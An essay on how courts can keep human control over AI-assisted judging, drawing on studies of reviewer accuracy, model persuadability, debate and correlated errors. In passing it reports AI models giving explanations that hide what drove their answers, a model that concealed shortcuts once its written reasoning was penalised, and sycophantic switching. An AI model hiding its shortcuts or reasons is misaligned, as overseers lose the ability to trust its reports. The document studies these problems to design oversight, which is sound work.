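Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human checks in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make it seem acceptable for governments to use flawed systems, and let officials blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed human checks work before it uses an algorithm.

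*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI. The courts tell lawyers to understand a tool's limitations and review its output carefully, and tell judges to validate its output independently. But nobody following these instructions can look up how often a tool fails at a given legal task, how serious the failures are, or how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Williams, who works for one of the state's appeals courts, found that existing studies measure only how often particular tools made errors at particular times.

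Williams also separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted case, from errors of omission, such as a missing case. A reviewer can find a misquotation by looking up the source. But, as Williams writes, "nothing in the output points to what is absent", so a reviewer has to redo the work to find an omission.

Green's critics can reply that people review better when they have enough time, suitable training and good tools. The Los Angeles study gives this reply some support:

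- **Time.** In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have been fatal. Students without AI, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, caught 8 of the 11 such defects put in front of them. But they also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had no such defect.
- **Tools.** With the assistant, students caught 9 of the 11 and wrongly rejected only 9% of the sound cases. Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations can make people accept more wrong answers. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither. A highlight sends the reader to the original text, whereas a summary gives the reader a reason to skip it.

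The evidence on training comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved an estimated 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year.

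Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed did not lead to many more bad rulings. But a party appeals only after noticing something wrong, so appeals are a poor measure of omissions. Mehmood and colleagues measured the judges' output, appeals and writing, but not how many of JudgeGPT's mistakes the judges caught.

Green is therefore too pessimistic about tasks like the one in Los Angeles, where a reviewer can compare each claim with a passage in the file. His argument is much stronger for omissions and for questions of legal judgment. More time would help with these too, but a judge who has to search the whole record again loses most of the time the AI system saved.

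### Models that decide cases

A court short of reviewers might ask a second AI system to check the reasoning, or even to decide the case. In *Judge AI* (2025), law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested GPT-4o as a judge. They gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

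GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had, while the judges had been swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. Some people will think the model was the better judge. Whether or not they are right, a judge reviewing its rulings might disagree with one out of sympathy for the defendant, which would not mean she had caught an error.

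A model that decides cases also has to resist a clever but weak argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The original judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side, and twenty models or settings acted as judge. The advocates were randomly assigned to sides, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy should have ruled for each advocate about half the time.

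They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one wins 75 times out of 100, *p* is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the better advocate's win rate.

Every model could be persuaded. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two sides and, separately, gave each model a one-sided argument against its initial answer.

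| Model acting as judge | Win rate in the most unequal pairing | Ruling changed when the order was swapped | Switched after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger thinking budget) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looks like the most independent judge in the first column of results but the worst in the others. It was hard to sway with the better of two arguments mainly because it could not identify the better one, so a court that measured only how often good advocates won would have chosen the wrong model.

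All of these models are now out of date, and the order of the arguments already affected the larger ones much less. But even for the least affected model, changing the order changed the winner in 11% of trials. Nobody ran the same test on human judges, but people are inconsistent about this too. When two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, they agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, compared with the 90 expected by chance.

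The one-sided test also suggests that a judge who tries out her tentative view on a chatbot may learn little about whether she is right by persuading it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier answer followed by a user's argument against that answer, it switched 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

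### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even if the order of the arguments changes which side a model picks, the reasons it writes will probably still be about the law. A judge could read a well-argued opinion for the employer and have no way of knowing that the model would have written an equally good one for the worker if her brief had come first.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question even when it was wrong, and they justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally reasoned in favour of one party and then named the other as the winner.

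Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives reviewers more to read. Developers can damage this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have underestimated the problem. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

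Human judges also reach some decisions before they find reasons for them, as Dane conceded. A reader can still test whether the published argument is sound, and can test an AI system's argument the same way. If the model cites page 12 of a deposition, the judge can read page 12. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to know whether the model will be reliable in the next case, or whether something other than the law influenced it. She would learn more about that by swapping the order of the briefs and running the model again than by reading its reasons.

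### Debate between models

Some researchers hope that a person who cannot check an AI system's reasoning could still judge a debate between two systems, since each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The debate would give that person some of the help that a court judge gets from opposing lawyers when assessing expert witnesses.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories they cannot read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and could support them with verified quotations. People who judged these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help.

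Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, again using weaker models as judges. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which might be wrong. They also did clearly better with a debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judge had not. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the comparison with judges answering alone gave mixed results.

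The 2026 persuasion experiment used a similar arrangement on much harder legal questions. Hearing both sides largely removed the problem of sycophancy, because there was no single user for the model to agree with, but the more skilful advocate still won too often. Using two copies of the same model as debaters should make their skill more equal. However, the copies would also be more likely to overlook the same things, and the judge would not hear about those from either side.

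## Adapting the courts' controls to AI reasoning

Judges who advise their colleagues on AI often begin by comparing it to a law clerk. Schlegel's *You Already Know How to Do This* tells judges that anyone who has worked with a clerk already knows how to work with AI. The Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* argues that every objection to AI drafts applies equally to clerks and staff attorneys, and that nobody has ever called signing their drafts an abdication of judicial authority. The second claim is wrong, since Josh Blackman accused Judge Ross of abdicating judicial authority in this way.

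Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that writing and thinking are so closely connected that an official with a duty to reason can breach that duty by letting a clerk or a machine write the reasons. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, reports a middle position from two experts, Pasquale and Forrest, who think AI can work through large records and act as a sounding board, as clerks do, but should not replace the judge's own judgment.

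Schlegel has since found a limit to his comparison. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, he describes asking a legal AI tool for a neutral bench memo. The tool checked the authorities, summarised the record and set out both sides' arguments without any obvious mistake. Then his clerk told him she thought the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide, and she was right. His instructions had not mentioned mootness, and checking every sentence of the memo would not have revealed the problem. He could add mootness to the instructions, but the clerk had noticed it without being told where to look.

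An AI system also differs from a clerk in other ways that affect how a judge can control it:

- A clerk usually knows less law than the judge, while an AI system may know more.
- AI produces text faster than anyone can read it.
- Copies of one model repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it.
- An AI system has no career or licence to lose.
- A court can log everything an AI system did and run it again. A clerk can't write the same memo twice without remembering the first one.

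The difference in knowledge suggests borrowing from the rules on experts. Judge Tashima argued in the California teachers' case that a judge can filter out a clerk's bad legal research but not a technical adviser's bad advice. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests administrative law as another model. Legislatures and courts oversee agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims, so they limit what they delegate and require agencies to give reasons and consider the whole record.

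Schlegel's tool does not fit neatly into either model, because it answered his questions well but missed another that an experienced clerk saw. A judge can instead decide for each point which model's rule to apply. She can treat a point as a clerk's work if she could check it against the file, and as an expert's opinion if she could not have worked it out herself.

### Eight controls and their nearest equivalents

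| Control | What makes it work in court | Nearest version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | The work comes back in a form the judge can check | Delegate according to how easily someone can check the answer |
| Stating a view first | The judge thinks before seeing the delegate's answer | Software withholds the AI's answer until the judge records a view |
| Disclosure and a right to answer | Someone with a stake sees the reasoning in time to correct it | The parties get the AI memo and its sources before the ruling |
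| De novo review | The judge has the same material and enough time | Fresh review of disputed points, and of a random sample of the rest |
| A second reader | The two readers miss different things | A reader who works differently, not another copy |
| Written reasons | Writing forces somebody to think | The judge writes the grounds, and AI may draft the rest |
| Appeal | The loser notices the error and a higher court looks again | The court keeps a log and searches other cases for the same error |
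| Personal accountability | Someone has something to lose | A named judge answers for the ruling, and a named official for the system |

### Limits on scope

In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court allowed a trial court to refer every Social Security case to a magistrate because the magistrate only gave advice on one question in each case, based on a closed record. An AI system that returns a finished forty-page opinion does not meet that condition. According to Williams, New York's courts allow judges to delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. That rule is hard to apply because whoever writes up the facts has to judge which ones matter.

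It is easier to divide the work by how someone can check it. Software can confirm that a case exists, search a deposition for a quotation and recalculate damages, but it cannot settle whether the manager's admission on page 47 puts his knowledge in genuine dispute, or whether an old precedent should cover a new kind of workplace.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software security. Conventional checking programs and formal proofs do not share a language model's blind spots, so they are good checks on its work. But a proof is only as good as its specification, the statement of what the software should do. A lawyer could likewise translate a filing deadline into logic and have a computer prove that the worker sued in time. If the lawyer chose the wrong starting date, the proof would be valid but its conclusion could still be false. Even with mechanical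 checks, the judge still has to examine the premises and look for what the draft omits.

Ghanem would also allow more autonomy when a mistake is easy to undo. A judge can correct a bad scheduling order the next day, but a tenant may not get her home back after a wrongful eviction.

### Stating a view first

A judge who notes a tentative view before reading a clerk's memo can later tell whether the memo changed her mind. This is easier to arrange with AI, because software can withhold the answer. Schlegel's *The Order of Work* proposes a system for courts that runs mechanical checks on every filing and then pauses. It unlocks tools for summarising the record only after a clerk or staff attorney certifies that they have considered the filings and completed an initial analysis. The drafting tools stay locked until the judge has also reviewed the record and set the direction.

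A certificate is weak evidence because anyone can tick a box. A few dated sentences giving the likely outcome, the main reason and what would change the judge's mind would be stronger evidence. In the warehouse case, the judge might write that the employer should win because nothing shows that the manager knew of the worker's report, and that evidence that he did know would change her mind. This gives her a specific question to put to the search tool, and the answer is on page 47.

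There is good evidence that separate judgments improve accuracy, though it comes from yes-or-no questions such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using ten datasets. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The separate arrangement was more accurate in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

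The gain came from adopting the AI's correct answers more often. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who simply saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. Separate judgment did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A judge who mainly wants to stop an AI system's mistakes should therefore record her own view first, but settle disagreements by going back to the evidence rather than by a vote.

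### Disclosure and a right to answer

Disclosure works for a magistrate judge's report because the losing party sees the report, cares about it and has time to object. AI work can be easier to show that party than a clerk's memo, since the prompts, sources and output already exist as files. Williams notes that New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and court employees as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure.

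If the judge in the warehouse case gave both sides the AI memo a week before ruling, the worker's lawyer could point out that the memo omits page 47. The lawyers could also see whether someone had asked the AI a loaded question, like Justice Lauwers's example about an employee's lack of productivity.

A judge might ask fewer candid questions if she knew that the parties would read them. To address this, the court could disclose only the material that contributed to the ruling and the questions that produced that material, and keep the rest sealed for auditors. It should also limit the length of what it discloses, because an AI system can easily produce a 200-page memo that nobody has time to answer. Disclosure helps parties without lawyers least, so the court should spend more of its own checking time on their cases.

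### Fresh review, and a sample of the rest

In one respect a judge can review AI work more fully than a magistrate judge's findings. She has access to everything the AI system read, whereas the judge in *Raddatz* could not see how the witnesses had behaved. But she lacks the time to read every document herself.

The mismatch is very large at the companies that build AI, where Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Courts are far from this point, but DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to remove regulations. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls this an abdication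 of the duty to deliberate and explain.

A court that cannot review everything afresh can do so for the points a party disputes and check a random sample of the rest. As an illustration, suppose 2% of an AI system's drafts are seriously wrong and the court checks 150 at random. If reviewers notice every error, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

If reviewers notice only 60% of the errors, each draft has a 1.2% chance of revealing one, and the figure drops to

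1 − 0.988¹⁵⁰ ≈ 84%

Finding no errors would therefore be only moderately reassuring. If reviewers notice 60% of errors and find none in 150 drafts, the court still cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about 3.3% of drafts are wrong.

The sample also does very little for most litigants. If the court issues 5,000 of these drafts in a year and 100 are seriously wrong, the sample will contain about three of those 100. The other 97 cases will be wrongly decided without a judge having looked at them. An audit can help the court decide whether to keep using the system, but each litigant is entitled to a decision in her own case. A sample might have revealed that the Louisiana court was not reading prisoners' petitions, but Nathan Brown would still have needed someone to read his.

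The audit is more useful for AI than for clerks, because the court can search other cases for the same error. If reviewers find that the system misread a deadline in one case, the court can correct the instructions, rerun the other 4,999 cases and have someone examine each one where the answer changes.

### A second reader who misses different things

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft. This works to the extent that the second clerk catches what the first one missed. Another illustration shows how much depends on this. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong and each of two readers, working alone, misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share of all drafts that are wrong and get past both is

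0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45%

If the second reader misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, the share is

0.05 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2%

A single reader would let through 1.5%. The independent second reader removes 70% of the remaining errors, and the similar one removes only 20%.

Ghanem expresses the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For readers who miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors,

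P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance

In the illustration, both readers miss 24% of the errors (0.3 × 0.8), with 9 percentage points coming from the product and 15 from the covariance. Even when people work separately, their errors covary somewhat, because some problems are hard for everybody. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

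Copies of one model are much worse in this respect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested groups of AI forecasters, and the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among *N* forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

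Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, as *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of that correlation would also appear among independent people, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but the multiple-choice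 results are harder to explain that way.

Agreement between AI reviewers can also be mistaken for accuracy. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people graded AI analyses of human rights cases. The models agreed with one another much more than the people did about how comprehensive the analyses were (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each model's grades matched the people's consensus only weakly. This does not prove the models wrong, because the people agreed so little that their consensus is a poor standard, but it does show that the models' agreement with one another is not evidence that they are right.

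Consistency has some value of its own, because two tenants whose cases have the same facts should get the same ruling. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models differ from one another on legal questions far less than people do. But if the models share a wrong answer, both tenants will get the wrong ruling.

The best second reader therefore works differently from the first. A citation checker, the opposing lawyer and a clerk with the original documents are likely to catch things that a second model would miss. The clerk should look at the documents before seeing the AI's conclusion because, as Ghanem points out, someone who reads the conclusion first is no longer independent of it.

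### Written reasons

Courts have treated an opinion as evidence that a judge worked through the arguments. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that AI weakens this evidence because it can produce persuasive, law-like text without the work of legal reasoning. It also shows that small changes to a model, its settings or a prompt can reverse the model's answer to a legal question. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how such text could make it easier to rubber-stamp decisions. An overworked official could sign a decision after one program recommends the result that similar past cases reached and another writes reasons for it.

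The nearest workable safeguard is for the judge to write the part of the opinion that decides the case. In the warehouse case, that might be half a page stating who wins, on which ground, and why the evidence about the manager's knowledge does or does not matter. An AI system could then draft the procedural history and the standard legal tests. This would not satisfy Dooling, who wants the official to write all the reasons, but the judge would keep much of the discipline of writing for the part that decides the case.

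Caputo notes that agencies must give their true reasons for a decision and may not invent plausible ones afterwards. He hopes that research into how models work internally, and monitoring of the reasoning they write out, could eventually assure us better than human officials can that the stated reasons are the true ones. A judge should not rely on this yet, because models' written reasoning sometimes omits things that influenced them. She can use the log to run a simpler test, in which she deletes page 47 from the record and runs the system again. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably did not depend on that page, even if the first draft cited the page as a reason.

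### Appeal

An appeal works when the losing party notices a mistake and other judges review the decision. AI weakens both safeguards. An omission is hard to notice in fluent writing, and an appeals court that screens cases with the same model the lower court used may overlook the same point.

Appeals courts also have little reason to defer to findings that a judge adopted unchanged from an AI system if nothing shows that she formed her own view. They could review such findings de novo, as Ulate proposes for prosecutors' drafts that judges adopt uncritically.

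A successful appeal normally corrects one case, but a model may have made the same mistake in hundreds, so a court that finds an error needs a way to tell others. In the United States, the federal courts' administrative office does not systematically track AI incidents at the national level, according to a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A shared register of errors that recorded the name and version of each system would let one chambers learn from another's mistake.

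### Personal accountability

A clerk who invents a case may be fired, and a lawyer who does so may be fined. An AI system faces no comparable penalty, so a person has to answer for its work. Courts are unlikely to accept that the software is to blame. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes a lawsuit over cancelled grants in which the US government argued that ChatGPT had classified them. The court replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted its classifications, which were therefore "the Government's own".

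Punishing the person who signed a decision does little good if that person had no real chance to find the mistake. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this arrangement "fictional human oversight" and lists what a reviewer needs, including expertise, time, evidence and the authority to change the outcome. It is fair to hold a judge responsible for a ruling she had time to check. The official who bought the AI system and set the caseload should be responsible for the system's error rate, because the judge controls neither the system nor the caseload. The closest equivalent to dismissing a clerk is withdrawing the system from every court that uses it.

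### What a low override rate means

Williams warns that a high acceptance rate may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Courts therefore can't measure human control just by counting how often judges reject AI drafts.

Suppose two judges each receive 200 drafts from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. A careful judge who catches every error will reject two drafts on average, for an override rate of 1%. An idle judge who signs everything will have a rate of zero. But the careful judge has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of receiving no bad drafts and also having a rate of zero, so 200 drafts are too few to reliably tell the judges apart. Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it, which is a fair conclusion after several thousand drafts but not after 200.

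An auditor can tell the two judges apart much faster by planting errors. If each judge gets five drafts with one known mistake in each, the idle judge will find none of them, while a judge who normally catches 80% of such mistakes has only about a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of missing all five.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI judgment in science that courts could adapt to test their reviewers. Someone independently establishes the right answer, keeps one verified copy and introduces a single known error into another. The tester then compares how reviewers do under neutral conditions and when explicitly asked for an audit, and records the time and the conditions of access. For courts, some of the errors should be omissions, such as leaving page 47 out of a summary of the manager's deposition. Auditors should use closed cases or altered copies that nobody can file,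 because Wingate's case shows how easily an unfinished draft can reach the public record.

If a judge records her view before reading the AI draft, the record shows when the draft changed her mind. Suppose she does this in 100 cases and the drafts agree with her in 85. In the other 15, she keeps her own view nine times and changes her mind six times, giving a reason each time. Her override rate is 9%, but her notes also show that the AI changed six outcomes, and anyone can check whether those changes were justified. An idle judge could write empty notes and always switch to the AI's answer, but the record would show that pattern and the planted errors would confirm it.

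European law may push institutions towards this kind of testing. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the system when necessary. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which can confirm that someone attended training and has a stop button, with an experiment, which can measure whether that person notices and corrects wrong outputs. The checklist is cheaper, but both judges in the illustration could pass it.

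### A procedure and what it costs

The following steps build on Schlegel's, but the judge must record a view before reading the AI's memo, and the parties get a chance to answer. The times are rough guesses for the judge's work on the warehouse motion.

1. **Set the limits.** The court decides in advance what AI may do in this type of case. Here it may search, summarise and draft, but not recommend who should win.
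2. **Run the mechanical checks.** Software verifies every citation and quotation in the filings and links them to the sources.
3. **Read and record a view (90 minutes).** The judge reads the briefs and the main evidence, then notes a tentative outcome, a reason and what would change her mind.
4. **Unlock the AI memo (30 minutes).** The system sets out each side's arguments and finds passages that might change the judge's mind. She reads those passages in the original.
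5. **Hear the parties (30 minutes).** Both sides get the memo and seven days to identify mistakes. The judge decides the disputed points afresh.
6. **Write the grounds (15 minutes).** The judge states the result and the decisive reasons in her own words, and AI may draft the rest.
7. **Check the draft (25 minutes).** A clerk who has not seen the memo compares the draft with the complaint, the evidence and the statute. The judge reads the final version and signs it.
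8. **Audit the system.** The court keeps the logs, checks a random sample, plants errors and repeats the tests whenever the model changes.

The judge spends 190 minutes on each motion, while reading only an AI memo and a draft might take 40. A judge with 240 such motions a year would spend 760 hours on them instead of 160, or nineteen working weeks instead of four. Checking 150 drafts at half an hour each would take another 75 hours, shared across the whole court.

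Few judges would have time to follow the full procedure for every order, so a court should reserve it for rulings that end a claim or affect someone's liberty or home. Routine orders could go through the mechanical checks and the audit, with a judge reviewing the matter from scratch whenever a party asks. The hours that clerks save on drafting could go to the comparison in step 7.

Schlegel suggests starting with limited matters such as interlocutory rulings (made before a case ends) and writ applications, which ask a higher court to step in. Short cases are a sensible place to test software, but courts should not assume that short applications are unimportant, since prisoners' petitions are often short.

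### If AI is more accurate than the judge

The strongest reason to reject this procedure is that it may produce worse decisions. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came where the AI alone was better than the people alone.

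Suppose an AI system gets 10 of 1,000 drafts wrong. A judge catches six of these, but she also overturns 4% of the 990 sound ones, or about 40. Wrong rulings rise from 10 to 44. Her review helps only if she overturns fewer than six of the sound drafts, or about 0.6%. With AI help, the law students in Los Angeles rejected 9% of sound cases.

Courts can reduce the damage by letting a judge depart from a draft on a factual point only if she can identify the mistake, such as a missing page or a miscalculated sum. This rule would stop many overrides based on a vague feeling that the AI is wrong. It would not help with questions that have no agreed answer, but it is also hard to show that the AI is more accurate on those questions, because no one can count errors until someone has established the right answers.

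One reply is that a ruling needs more than accuracy to be legitimate. Grimmelman and colleagues see adjudication as a social process that justifies the use of power through reasoning people can accept as rational. Among the scholars they cite, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in some settings those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, while Eugene Volokh defends treating an AI judge as equivalent to a human one if its work is as good. The legitimacy argument is persuasive for new or contested questions of law, where a ruling makes a choice on the public's behalf. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a debt collector sued two days late. It also doesn't justify a judge signing a ruling without reading it, because her signature adds no human reasoning.

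Another reply is that people should be able to contest decisions made about them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI, rather than on whether the person facing the decision can understand, question and change it. A litigant may reasonably want to be able to do this even if the system is right 99% of the time, because it may be wrong in her case. But this supports disclosure and a right to answer more than it supports requiring a human signature. An AI system could give her unlimited time to object, which a busy judge cannot. She still needs a person to turn to if she thinks the system's instructions are unfair, since the system will apply the same instructions to her objection.

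The reply based on accountability is that somebody must answer for the harm and be able to stop the system. Ghanem acknowledges that this rests on current law, which a country could change. He argues that however good the machines become, people will still have to decide what the system ought to do, take responsibility for it and halt it when necessary. None of these functions requires a person to approve every output.

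Together these replies justify less human review in some cases than the eight steps require. For a default judgment, a court could reasonably rely on an audited system that had proved more accurate than the court's staff, as long as any debtor could insist on a judge. The court would also have to tell debtors plainly that no judge had read their case.
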